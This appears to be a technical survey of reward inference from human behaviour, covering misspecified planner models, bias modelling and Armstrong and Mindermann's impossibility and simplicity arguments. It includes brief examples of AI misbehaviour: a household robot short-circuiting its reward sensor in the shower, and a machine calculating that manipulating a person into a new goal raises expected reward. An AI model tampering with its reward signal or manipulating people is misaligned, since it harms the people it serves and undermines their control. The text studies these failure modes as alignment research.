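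1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, they are also at most $\epsilon$ apart.
3. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different planners.

Condition 1, the important one, requires the observer's answer to be within $\epsilon$ of what the person wants, whatever that is. Condition 2 requires the same accuracy when the assumed planner is right, and condition 3 ensures that the observer never sees behaviour impossible under her model.

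The definition needs a measure of how far apart two reward functions are, and ordinary distance doesn't work well. Doubling every reward can move a function a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are very close but encourage opposite behaviour. For each reward function, Skalse and Abate therefore take the smallest of all the versions that differ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes, and rescale it to length 1. Their measure is half the straight-line distance between the two resulting vectors. A distance of 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 that they rank them in opposite order. At 0.5, the vectors are 60 degrees apart.

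Skalse and Abate also give exact conditions for meeting a stricter standard, which requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, or the same ranking of all policies.

| Assumed planner | The observer still gets the best policies right if the person… | The observer still gets the whole ranking right if the person… |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | (no wrong planner is harmless) | (no wrong planner is harmless) |
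| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | is a Boltzmann planner with a different positive $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | acts as this planner would under some reward function with the same best policies | is the same kind of planner with a different positive $\beta$ |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless by this standard because it only multiplies every inferred reward by the same number. Other errors can preserve the best policy but misjudge the remaining options. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 to someone who picks the best option 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ concludes that A is worth $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ more than each of the others, and that B and C are equally good. She would correctly give the person A, but if A ran out, she would see no reason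 to prefer B to C.

A person may also demonstrate some of her goals more reliably than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature of the reward function its own $\beta$, representing how much care the demonstrator takes over that feature. An observer who assumes a single $\beta$ can conclude that she doesn't care about a feature when she was only paying it too little attention. This error changes how the inferred reward ranks policies as well as its scale. To correct it, the robot explains which features it is unsure about so that the person can give extra demonstrations that address them.

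### Small errors in the discount factor

No entry in the table allows for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error in either can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. If the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, none of the three standard planners is $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same is true if her transition probabilities are slightly wrong.

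In the two-bus example, the student gets 2 for each day at the library and has a discount factor of 0.5, so the red bus is worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ more to her than the blue one. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.6 might conclude that she gets 100 for each day at the library and loses 59 whenever she rides the red bus. The red bus is then still worth $0.6 \times 100 - 59 = 1$ more, so this reward function fits her behaviour perfectly. But if a machine plans for her using this reward function and her real discount factor, the red bus is worth $0.5 \times 100 - 59 = -9$ relative to the blue one, and the machine sends her to the beach every day. If the observer had assumed 0.51, a larger reward and a larger loss would have had the same effect.

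The machine would choose the right bus if it planned with the observer's wrong discount factor, because the two errors would cancel. But then it would only be repeating the student's most frequent choice, which it could do without a reward function.

This is a worst case, like the earlier result about changed transitions. The observer could choose less extreme numbers than 100 and −59.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about small errors in the policy itself, which can arise because the observer has limited data. No continuous planner, meaning one for which a slight change in rewards produces only a slight change in behaviour, guarantees a distance below 1 when the observed policy is slightly off. For example, someone who picks A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but has the opposite preference.

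This error matters little if $\beta$ is 1, because both people are then nearly indifferent, and giving either of them the wrong option lowers their reward by only about 0.004. The distance doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward function to the same length. The loss could be much larger if $\beta$ is unknown and may be very low. Skalse and Abate consider excluding reward functions that are close to zero, but they show that a minimum size isn't enough, because shaping can bring a tiny reward function up to any size.

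### When a better planner gives better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also start with a negative result. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers $\theta$, and their observer picks the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the assumed planner. They measure the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two planners choose with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different.

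When actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal, a small error in the assumed planner can cause a large error in the inferred $\theta$. For any assumed planner and any finite record of actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the assumed planner's, in every state and for every $\theta$. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, yet the observer's squared error in $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible.

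The construction biases the person toward exactly the actions in the record. In an example from Hong and colleagues, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and someone with $\theta$ near 0 wants low numbers while someone with $\theta$ near 1 wants high ones. The observer sees a single choice, 1, and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. The person actually wants low numbers but greatly overvalues a narrow range next to 1. This range can be so narrow that the bias barely affects her behaviour overall. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the record so precisely and because the record, though made up of her most likely actions, may not be representative of her behaviour.

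They then give a condition that rules such cases out, *strong log-concavity*. For both the real and the assumed planner, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as $\theta$ varies, at a rate of at least some positive number $c$. If $\theta^*$ is the truth, $\tilde\theta$ the observer's estimate, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big].$$

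The average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the planner's error halves the upper bound on the squared error in the rewards. The proof works because the curvature makes a wrong $\theta$ fit the data noticeably worse, and a small planner error can offset only a small loss of fit.

Hong and colleagues explain the condition informally: an action that becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises must not become more attractive again as $\theta$ rises further. They give a nine-square grid in which this fails, because going up is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The guarantee also depends on the size of $c$. For a Boltzmann planner with $\beta = 1$ who chooses between A and B, where $\theta$ is the difference in reward, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking A. The curvature is 0.20 when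 $p$ is 73% and 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, so the guarantee is about twenty times weaker in the second case.

If some change in $\theta$ has no effect on behaviour, there is no curvature in that direction and the condition fails. The theorem therefore excludes potential shaping, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the data determine $\theta$ uniquely. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds, and that ordinary distance between parameters poorly measures how much two reward functions differ.

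Both sets of theorems are correct, because a small error in the planner leads to only a small error in the estimated reward when the observer knows enough about the form of the reward function. For example, if the observer already knows that the student cares only about days at the library, assuming a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5 changes the estimate from 2 per day to 1.67, which is too small an error to harm her choice of bus. The estimate of 100 and −59 was possible only because the observer could choose the values of the library and the red bus together.

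Even then, "proportional" can be a weak guarantee. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the average KL divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\tilde\gamma$ the assumed discount factor and $\gamma^*$ the person's own. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. An observer who assumed that the person picked among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, so a limit of 500 says nothing useful.

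Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three gridworlds of 32 squares, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer one worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of slipping. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were too short-sighted. The observer assumed neither bias and inferred the value of the distant goal. Small differences between the assumed and real policies led to small errors in the inferred value.

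Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position, and its assumed planner started out as a near-optimal pilot. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation model into that planner, the error in the inferred position shrank, with no sign of a sudden failure.

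Each of these experiments had a single unknown number, so the observer could not trade one reward off against another as in the bus example. The researchers also knew where the pad was when they built their better model of the players, an advantage that an observer trying to find out what people want doesn't have.

### Biases that mislead and biases that inform

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, test a wider range of biases. They start from the Bellman equation of a perfect planner,

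$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big),$$

and change one part of it at a time.

| Part of the equation | What replaces it | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average weighted towards better actions | Random error |
| $T$ | $T^n$, rescaled to sum to 1 | Illusion of control if $n > 1$ |
| $T$ | $T e^{\omega(r + \gamma V)}$, rescaled to sum to 1 | Optimism if $\omega > 0$, pessimism if $\omega < 0$ |
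| $r$ | A logarithm of its size, with losses multiplied by $c$ | Loss aversion if $c > 1$, and less sensitivity to large amounts |
| $r + \gamma V$ | The larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha V$ | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| $r + \gamma V$ | $(r + V)/(1 + kV)$ | Hyperbolic discounting |
| $\gamma$ | A smaller number, or a cut-off after $h$ steps | Short-sightedness |

An example shows why it matters whether the observer models such a bias correctly. A student on her way to a concert passes a bakery, and if she stops for cake she will miss the concert. The concert is worth 10 to her and the cake is worth 4. The observer knows the concert's value but thinks the cake is equally likely to be worth −1, 4 or 9 to her. The student is short-sighted and considers only the next few minutes, so she stops for cake.

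An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ calculates that she would stop with probability 27% if cake were worth 9 to her, but only 0.25% if it were worth 4. When she stops, he becomes 99% sure that it is worth 9. His probability for the true value falls from 33% to under 1%, so watching her makes his estimate worse.

If he knows that she is short-sighted, he correctly rules out −1, and his probability for the truth rises to 50%. A perfect planner would go to the concert in all three cases, so his probability would stay at 33%. The short-sighted student's mistake is informative because whether she makes it depends on how much she likes cake.

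Chan and colleagues found both effects in simulations. They generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions for each. An observer watched up to 30 steps and updated his beliefs exactly, by Bayes' rule. His score was the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. When the observer treated systematic biases as Boltzmann noise, he could score worse than if he had kept his initial beliefs. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences in loss between correctly modelled biases.

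The observer could avoid most of this damage without an exact model. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed cut-off, gave better results than ignoring short-sightedness.

An observer who knew the person's planner exactly could learn more from a biased planner than from a perfect one. This was true at some strength of every type of bias except the one that altered rewards. With 30 steps of data, a strong optimism bias was the most informative.

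The effect also appeared in a driving simulator. A driver wanted to merge into a lane with two other cars, and the observer had to infer which of four weights she gave to keeping up her speed. An observer who considers all four equally likely has a log loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever their weight, so the observer learned almost nothing and his loss was 1.383. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The loss then fell to 0.690, which means the observer learned about as much as he would from the answer to one yes-or-no question. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

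These gains depend on a model of the person's bias that nobody has for real people. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they needed the true reward functions to score the observer's answers. With real people, they would have had to infer the reward functions from what people did or reported, and any mistake in their assumptions about bias would have carried over into the reward functions they scored against.

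## Why learning goals and planner together has no unique answer without restrictions

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in only a few lines that an observer who considers every possible planner can't rule out any reward function. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, but that argument depends on a conjecture.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof has every advantage. She knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so she can predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching. The policy involves no randomness, and all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Their first theorem has two parts:

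1. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.
2. For every planner $p$ and every policy $\pi$ that $p$ can produce, there is a reward function $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

To prove part 1, take the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Part 2 just restates what "can produce" means.

Suppose a student takes the red bus to the library every day. She might still want only to be at the beach, because one possible planner chooses the red bus whatever her goal is.

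Excluding planners that ignore goals barely helps. Consider a planner that finds the best policy for every reward function except a love of the beach, for which it sends people to the library. This planner responds to goals and still fits the student's behavior. The student has only one reward function, so the observer never sees what her planner would do with a different one.

Observing the student in more environments doesn't help either. Suppose the planner $D$ takes a world model $w$ as well as a reward function $r$. Let $D(w, r) = \pi_w$ for every $r$, where $\pi_w$ is what the student does in environment $w$. This planner fits her behaviour in every environment, with any reward function.

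Bayesian inference doesn't avoid the problem, because the observer needs to know how likely the behaviour is under each goal:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

Each $P(\pi \mid R, p)$ is 1 if $p(R) = \pi$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total prior probability of the planners that would turn this goal into this behaviour. Suppose the observer initially thinks that the student is equally likely to want the library or the beach, and that 99% of people pursue their goals while 1% work against them. After one trip to the library, she is 99% sure that the student wants to be there, and she is still 99% sure after a thousand trips. The 99% comes from her assumption about planners.

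Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such explanations "prediction-identical". Because they always predict the same behaviour, observing more behaviour never changes their relative probability, but they can imply very different treatment of the person. A comment under the essay gives an example. A machine might infer that people don't really want coffee and drink it only because of some limitation, such as being unable to wake up without it. It might equally infer that people want heroin, since those who try it go on to seek it, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. Either theory can fit everything people do, given a suitable account of their irrationality.

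Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. To infer goals from behaviour, the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and she can't get these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*.

### Three explanations that fit everyone

Part 1 of the theorem provides one planner for each reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three planner-reward pairs, which they call *degenerate*, that an observer can build from any policy without understanding the person.

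The pairs use two planners. The *indifferent* planner $p_\pi$ follows the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. The *greedy* planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The pairs also use a reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for taking the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other action.

| Pair | What it implies about the student | What a machine would do to maximise her reward |
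|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | She has no goals and acts as she does regardless | Anything, since every outcome scores 0 |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | She wants to do exactly what she does | Copy her |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | She hates whatever she does and always picks the worst action | Anything except what she would do |

All three pairs produce her policy $\pi$. The indifferent planner does so by definition. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest reward in each state, which under $R_\pi$ is the action she takes. The negated greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, which under $-R_\pi$ is also the action she takes, with a reward of −1.

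None of these pairs allows for an occasional mistake. Alice, the procrastinator in Steinhardt and Evans's example, waits eight days to write a paper. She makes no mistakes under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and makes the worst possible mistake every day under the negated greedy pair. None of them helps an observer tell whether Alice cares about the paper and is putting it off against her own interests.

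### Reversed goals

The negated greedy pair is a special case of the reversal from the example with options A and B, which works for any pair that fits because the minus signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The same proof works if the planner also takes a world model as input. Define $(-D)(w, r) = D(w, -r)$. Then $(-D)(w, -r) = D(w, r)$ in every environment $w$, so no choice of environments can distinguish $(D, r)$ from $(-D, -r)$. A second environment can distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, because shaping depends on the transition probabilities, but the proof for negation does not use those probabilities.

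Other changes besides negation work this way. Let $g$ be any one-to-one way of turning reward functions into other reward functions, such as swapping the rewards for the library and the beach. A new planner that first undoes $g$ and then plans as $p$ would, when paired with the reward function $g(R)$, produces the same policy as $(p, R)$. With the swap, the student loves the beach but plans as if she loved the library.

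Opposite goals can also both be plausible explanations of the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which almost certainly wins, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both lead her to call.

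An observer could wait for a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards. If she still calls when she is sure to win, most people would conclude that she wants the money. This assumes that she uses what she knows to get what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that everyday judgements about other people contain many such assumptions. Asking Alice what she wants has the same problem, because her answer is one more action, and a planner that works against her goals could make her answer wrongly every time.

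### How much a machine could lose

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that if every reward function remains possible, there is a limit to how well even a cautious policy can serve all of them.

Everitt and colleagues consider a machine that observes rewards directly, but the rewards it observes may be wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot does badly by staying in the shower if that reading is false, and by baking cakes instead if the shower reading is right and the reading for cakes is false. Without some assumption about which readings can be wrong, the robot can't tell what to do.

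Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a machine that has watched a person, treating her policy as a corrupted signal of her reward function. Let $V_R^{\pi}$ be the expected total reward if the machine follows policy $\pi$ and the person's reward function is $R$. The machine's regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

Now compare $R$ with $-R$. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of every total, so the best policy for $-R$ is the worst for $R$. Adding the two regrets gives

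$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}.$$

The right-hand side is the most that any policy could lose under $R$. Since the two regrets add up to this amount, at least one of them is half of it or more. Choosing the $R$ that maximizes the right-hand side gives the theorem that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

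Suppose the machine has to give someone A or B, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2, from giving her something worth −1 when the other option was worth 1. If the machine tosses a coin to choose, its worst-case expected regret is 1, half the maximum.

With more than two options, the machine can't guarantee even that its regret will be at most half the maximum. If it chooses among ten options, it must choose at least one of them no more than 10% of the time. If that option is worth 1 and the other nine are worth −1, the machine's regret is at least 1.8 out of a maximum of 2.

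The machine can face such a loss even when it isn't completely ignorant. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers a case with only two candidate reward functions, each of which rewards being in a different state. No policy can do better in the worst case than alternating between the two states, which loses half of the attainable value whichever candidate is true.

The machine can't infer from a worst-case bound which goals are likely. Giving people what they usually choose may serve nearly everyone well, but the machine has no guarantee of this.

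Even an unlikely reward function can affect what a machine does. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can manipulate someone into pursuing a new goal. If she then pursues it competently, one explanation is that the machine has overridden her real goals. Another is that her goals always included pursuing the new one once manipulated. Suppose the machine gives the second explanation a probability of 1%. If it leaves her alone, she gets a total reward of 10 under either explanation. If it makes her pursue something very easy, she gets 100 if the second explanation is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. Her expected reward from manipulation is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 \approx 10.4$, which is more than 10, so the machine manipulates her.

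A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of a draft by Armstrong and Mindermann objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved its regret bound. The reviewer reasoned that a planner that might distort a person's goals in any way plays the same role as a sensor that might distort rewards in any way. The reviewer advised putting less emphasis on the bound and more on the claim about simplicity, which was new.

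### Preferring the simplest explanation

Impossibility results like this one are common in machine learning, where they are called no-free-lunch theorems. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people expect 10 because they prefer the simplest rule that fits, a principle called Occam's razor. An observer could likewise choose the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the human's behavior.

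Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program in the language $L$ that outputs a description of $x$. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because a program that prints them has to contain more or less the whole list. A common prior based on this measure gives each object a weight of $2^{-K_L(x)}$, so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

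Their argument uses six operations, each of which takes only a short program:

1. $f_1(p) = (p, 0)$ combines a planner with the zero reward function.
2. $f_2(R) = (p_g, R)$ combines a reward function with the greedy planner.
3. $f_3(p, R) = p(R)$ runs a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
4. $f_4(p, R) = (-p, -R)$ negates both.
5. $f_5(\pi) = p_\pi$ turns a policy into the planner that always follows it.
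6. $f_6(\pi) = R_\pi$ turns a policy into the reward function for following it.

Starting from any pair that fits the person, a program can build the degenerate pairs by chaining these operations:

$$f_1(f_5(f_3(p,R))) = (p_\pi, 0), \qquad f_2(f_6(f_3(p,R))) = (p_g, R_\pi).$$

Applying $f_4$ to the greedy pair gives its negation. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *$c$-reasonable* if these three constructions, and $f_4$ on its own, each add at most $c$ to the complexity of any pair.

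Suppose the simplest pair that fits the person has complexity $m$. In a $c$-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs has complexity at most $m + c$. Similarly, $(-p, -R)$ is at most $c$ more complex than $(p, R)$. Negating twice gives back the original pair, so the complexities of $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ differ by at most $c$.

Both results are proved, but how much they imply depends on $c$. Under the prior above, a difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, and 100 bits by about $10^{30}$. If $c$ were 100, the degenerate pairs could be "among the simplest" and still be far less probable than a sensible pair. The NeurIPS reviewer raised this issue about Armstrong and Mindermann's draft, which used a similar constant, and asked for an upper limit on the constant. The published version gives no number. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the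 operations are short in ordinary programming languages, since finding the best action, for example, takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

For negation, $c$ should be very small because the two pairs differ by two minus signs. Favoring one pair over the other would depend on details of the programming language, such as whether finding a maximum is easier to program than finding a minimum. Such details are a poor basis for deciding whether someone loves or hates the library.

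### Changing the measure of simplicity

The observer could choose a different programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their conclusion is false in some languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible planner and reward function, while every other pair takes a very long program. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the designer can make that constant as large as they like, and it is an open problem what makes a language "reasonable".

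This doesn't solve the observer's problem, because the language's designer would already need to know the answer. Armstrong thinks people are in a similar position. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he suggests that evolution gave people a kind of empathy machinery that makes certain explanations of other people's behaviour feel simple. The same explanations would be complicated to a machine without it.

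The observer could also count running time. The greedy planner is slow because it calls the program for $R_\pi$ once for every available action, and each call runs the whole policy. But this doesn't penalise the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy pairs can be nearly as fast if planners may read the program that computes the reward function. Such a planner recognises a program for $R_\pi$, finds the policy inside it and runs the policy once.

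Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some states with the greedy pair in the others, since such a combination can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

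Armstrong and Mindermann expect similar tricks to work for many other measures, but they don't prove this. In his introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's earlier version of the argument, Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties used in practice in machine learning. He still finds the proof suggestive.

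### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

The argument so far shows that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but not that they are simpler than the sensible one. If the sensible pair were the simplest, an observer who always chose the simplest pair would still find it.

Some chess programs search for good moves using a formula for scoring positions. The shortest description of such a program's behaviour is probably the search procedure plus the formula, because a list of its moves in every possible position would be astronomically long. The greedy pair needs a description of the policy, and the shortest one contains that same search procedure and formula, so the greedy pair is slightly longer than the sensible pair. For such a program, choosing the simplest pair might well give the right answer, or at least the right answer up to a minus sign.

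Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that people are different and that any sensible pair for a human policy is well above the minimum. By "sensible" they mean a pair that agrees with human judgements about rationality. The conjecture is easier to assess with a standard identity, which holds up to a comparatively small error:

$$K(p, R) \approx K(\pi) + K(p, R \mid \pi).$$

The last term is the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair given the policy as input. This term is close to 0 for the degenerate pairs. The conjecture therefore amounts to saying that someone who knew everything a person would ever do would still need a lot more information to specify the sensible pair.

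Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate pairs. One is that human irrationality is very complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get the size of every such bias right. This shows that the pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the degenerate pairs. The policy already specifies what people would pay for chocolate and wine, so all of this complexity could be part of the policy's own complexity, $K(\pi)$, which the degenerate pairs have to include as well.

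Their argument from disagreement is better because it concerns the last term. Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the rational choices in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices violate standard decision theory, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people report about their own values. If people who see the same behaviour divide it differently into goals and mistakes, the behaviour alone doesn't seem to determine the division. Thirty independent yes-or-no disagreements would take 30 bits to settle. Still, several of the resulting pairs of planner and goals might be acceptable, and the simplest acceptable pair could be close to the minimum complexity.

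The remaining argument is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and failed. This is weak evidence because none of them had a complete human policy to work from, and nobody can search through all short programs.

The NeurIPS draft contained a formal theorem in place of the conjecture. According to the reviewer's summary, Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that some function $B$ of the sensible pair remained complex even for someone who knew the policy $\pi$. A natural candidate for $B$ gives the size of the person's mistake in every situation. The sensible pair determines both $\pi$ and $B$, so it must be about as complex as the two together. The degenerate pairs are only about as complex as $\pi$, so they are simpler.

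The reviewer objected that the assumption was strong and unjustified. It is also very close to the conclusion, because $B$ can be hard to compute from the policy only if the pair is hard to compute too. After reading a reply, the reviewer found the explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without human data, and that existing methods perform well enough even though they don't recover the true reward function. The second objection is fair for imitation, but not for a machine that is supposed to correct people's mistakes.

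### The comparison with physics

The argument about simplicity may prove too much, because a very similar argument seems to apply to physics. A physicist explains the history of the universe, $E$, by combining initial conditions $C$ with laws $L$, so that $L(C) = E$. This explanation also has degenerate rivals. In one, the initial conditions are empty and the only law is that $E$ happens, while in another, the initial conditions already contain all of $E$ and the laws do nothing. A short program can build either rival from the correct laws and conditions, so the complexity of each is within a constant of the minimum.

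The reasons for thinking that the sensible pair is complex also apply to the true laws and conditions in physics. These are complicated, they contain information that the history alone doesn't, such as what would have happened otherwise, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. Yet most scientists think that preferring simple theories helps them find the laws of nature.

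Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that choosing the wrong theory does physicists no practical harm if the alternatives always make the same predictions. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires. It is less plausible than general relativity, but an engineer could use it just as well. An observer who attributes the wrong goals to someone can also predict her behavior perfectly, but a machine that acts on those goals will pursue something she doesn't want.

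This answer is incomplete, since physicists want to know not only what will happen but also what would have happened under other conditions, for example if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is that $E$ happens, posting the codes would have changed nothing. Physicists therefore care about separating laws from conditions too, and a degenerate separation could mislead them badly.

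A more convincing difference is that physicists can observe the same laws under many different conditions, such as by dropping a ball from different heights. Someone observing a person can never give that person's planner a different reward function and see what behavior results.

The comparison does show that simplicity can't be rejected just because the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. Every successful theory has rivals that are nearly as simple, and scientists cope with them. To reject simplicity altogether, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need their conjecture, which remains open.

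The result about negation doesn't need the conjecture. Physics has a similar symmetry. Physicists could call the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative without changing any prediction. They can choose the signs by convention because nobody is trying to maximise charge, but an observer can't decide that way whether a person wants to live or die.

### Looking inside the person

The commenter Veedrac, whom Armstrong quotes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, objects that negating a mathematical function differs from negating a physical person. Simplicity may fail to distinguish $(p, R)$ from $(-p, -R)$, but it might still distinguish someone who competently pursues good outcomes from someone who is systematically incompetent at pursuing bad ones. Armstrong replies that having a particular set of preferences is an interpretation people choose, not a fact about the world,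 and that it feels natural because people tend to choose the same one.

Veedrac responds with an analogy to temperature. A thermometer could show larger numbers for hotter things or for colder things, and simplicity doesn't determine which scale is right. Either way, some things are hotter than others. Similarly, a person may in fact like some things more than others, whatever numbers an observer uses to represent this.

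The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it concerns only what an observer can learn from a policy. If liking something is a state of the brain, the observer could in principle look for it there. The question is whether this new kind of evidence would be enough.

Armstrong doubts it. He describes a simple agent that presses a left button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a right button until someone flips the switch again, and so on. That is the agent's entire program, so the observer has nothing further to discover. But its goals remain open to interpretation:

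- The agent wants to press the left button, and flipping the switch is like coercive brain surgery.
- The agent wants to press the right button, and flipping the switch frees it from an annoying obligation.
- The agent always wants to press whichever button it is pressing, and the switch changes what it enjoys.

One commenter suggested checking whether flipping the switch harms the agent's evolutionary fitness. If it does, flipping the switch has damaged the agent, and the original behaviour shows its real goal. But this assumes that an agent's goals match what evolution favours, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly untrue of humans.

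In a 2020 talk, Armstrong made a similar point with a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences combine to produce actions. If someone erases the labels, an observer can swap "knowledge" and "preferences" without changing how the diagram works. Similarly, a variable called "probability of winning" in Alice's poker program would reveal a lot about what she wants, but a brain has no named variables.

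After the talk, Daniel Filan suggested that people mean more by a preference than just something in the head that affects decisions. For example, someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that researchers need a richer notion. He said that even his diagram rules out a huge number of possibilities, though not nearly enough.

### How much has to be added?

A few obvious assumptions might be enough to identify a person's goals, even if behaviour and simplicity aren't. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier essay described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. A reward function that ranks being stabbed above making the sandwich is clearly wrong, and so is one that ranks them equally, so this example alone rules out the reversed and zero reward functions. The commenter concluded that a modest number of such examples might narrow the candidates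 enough.

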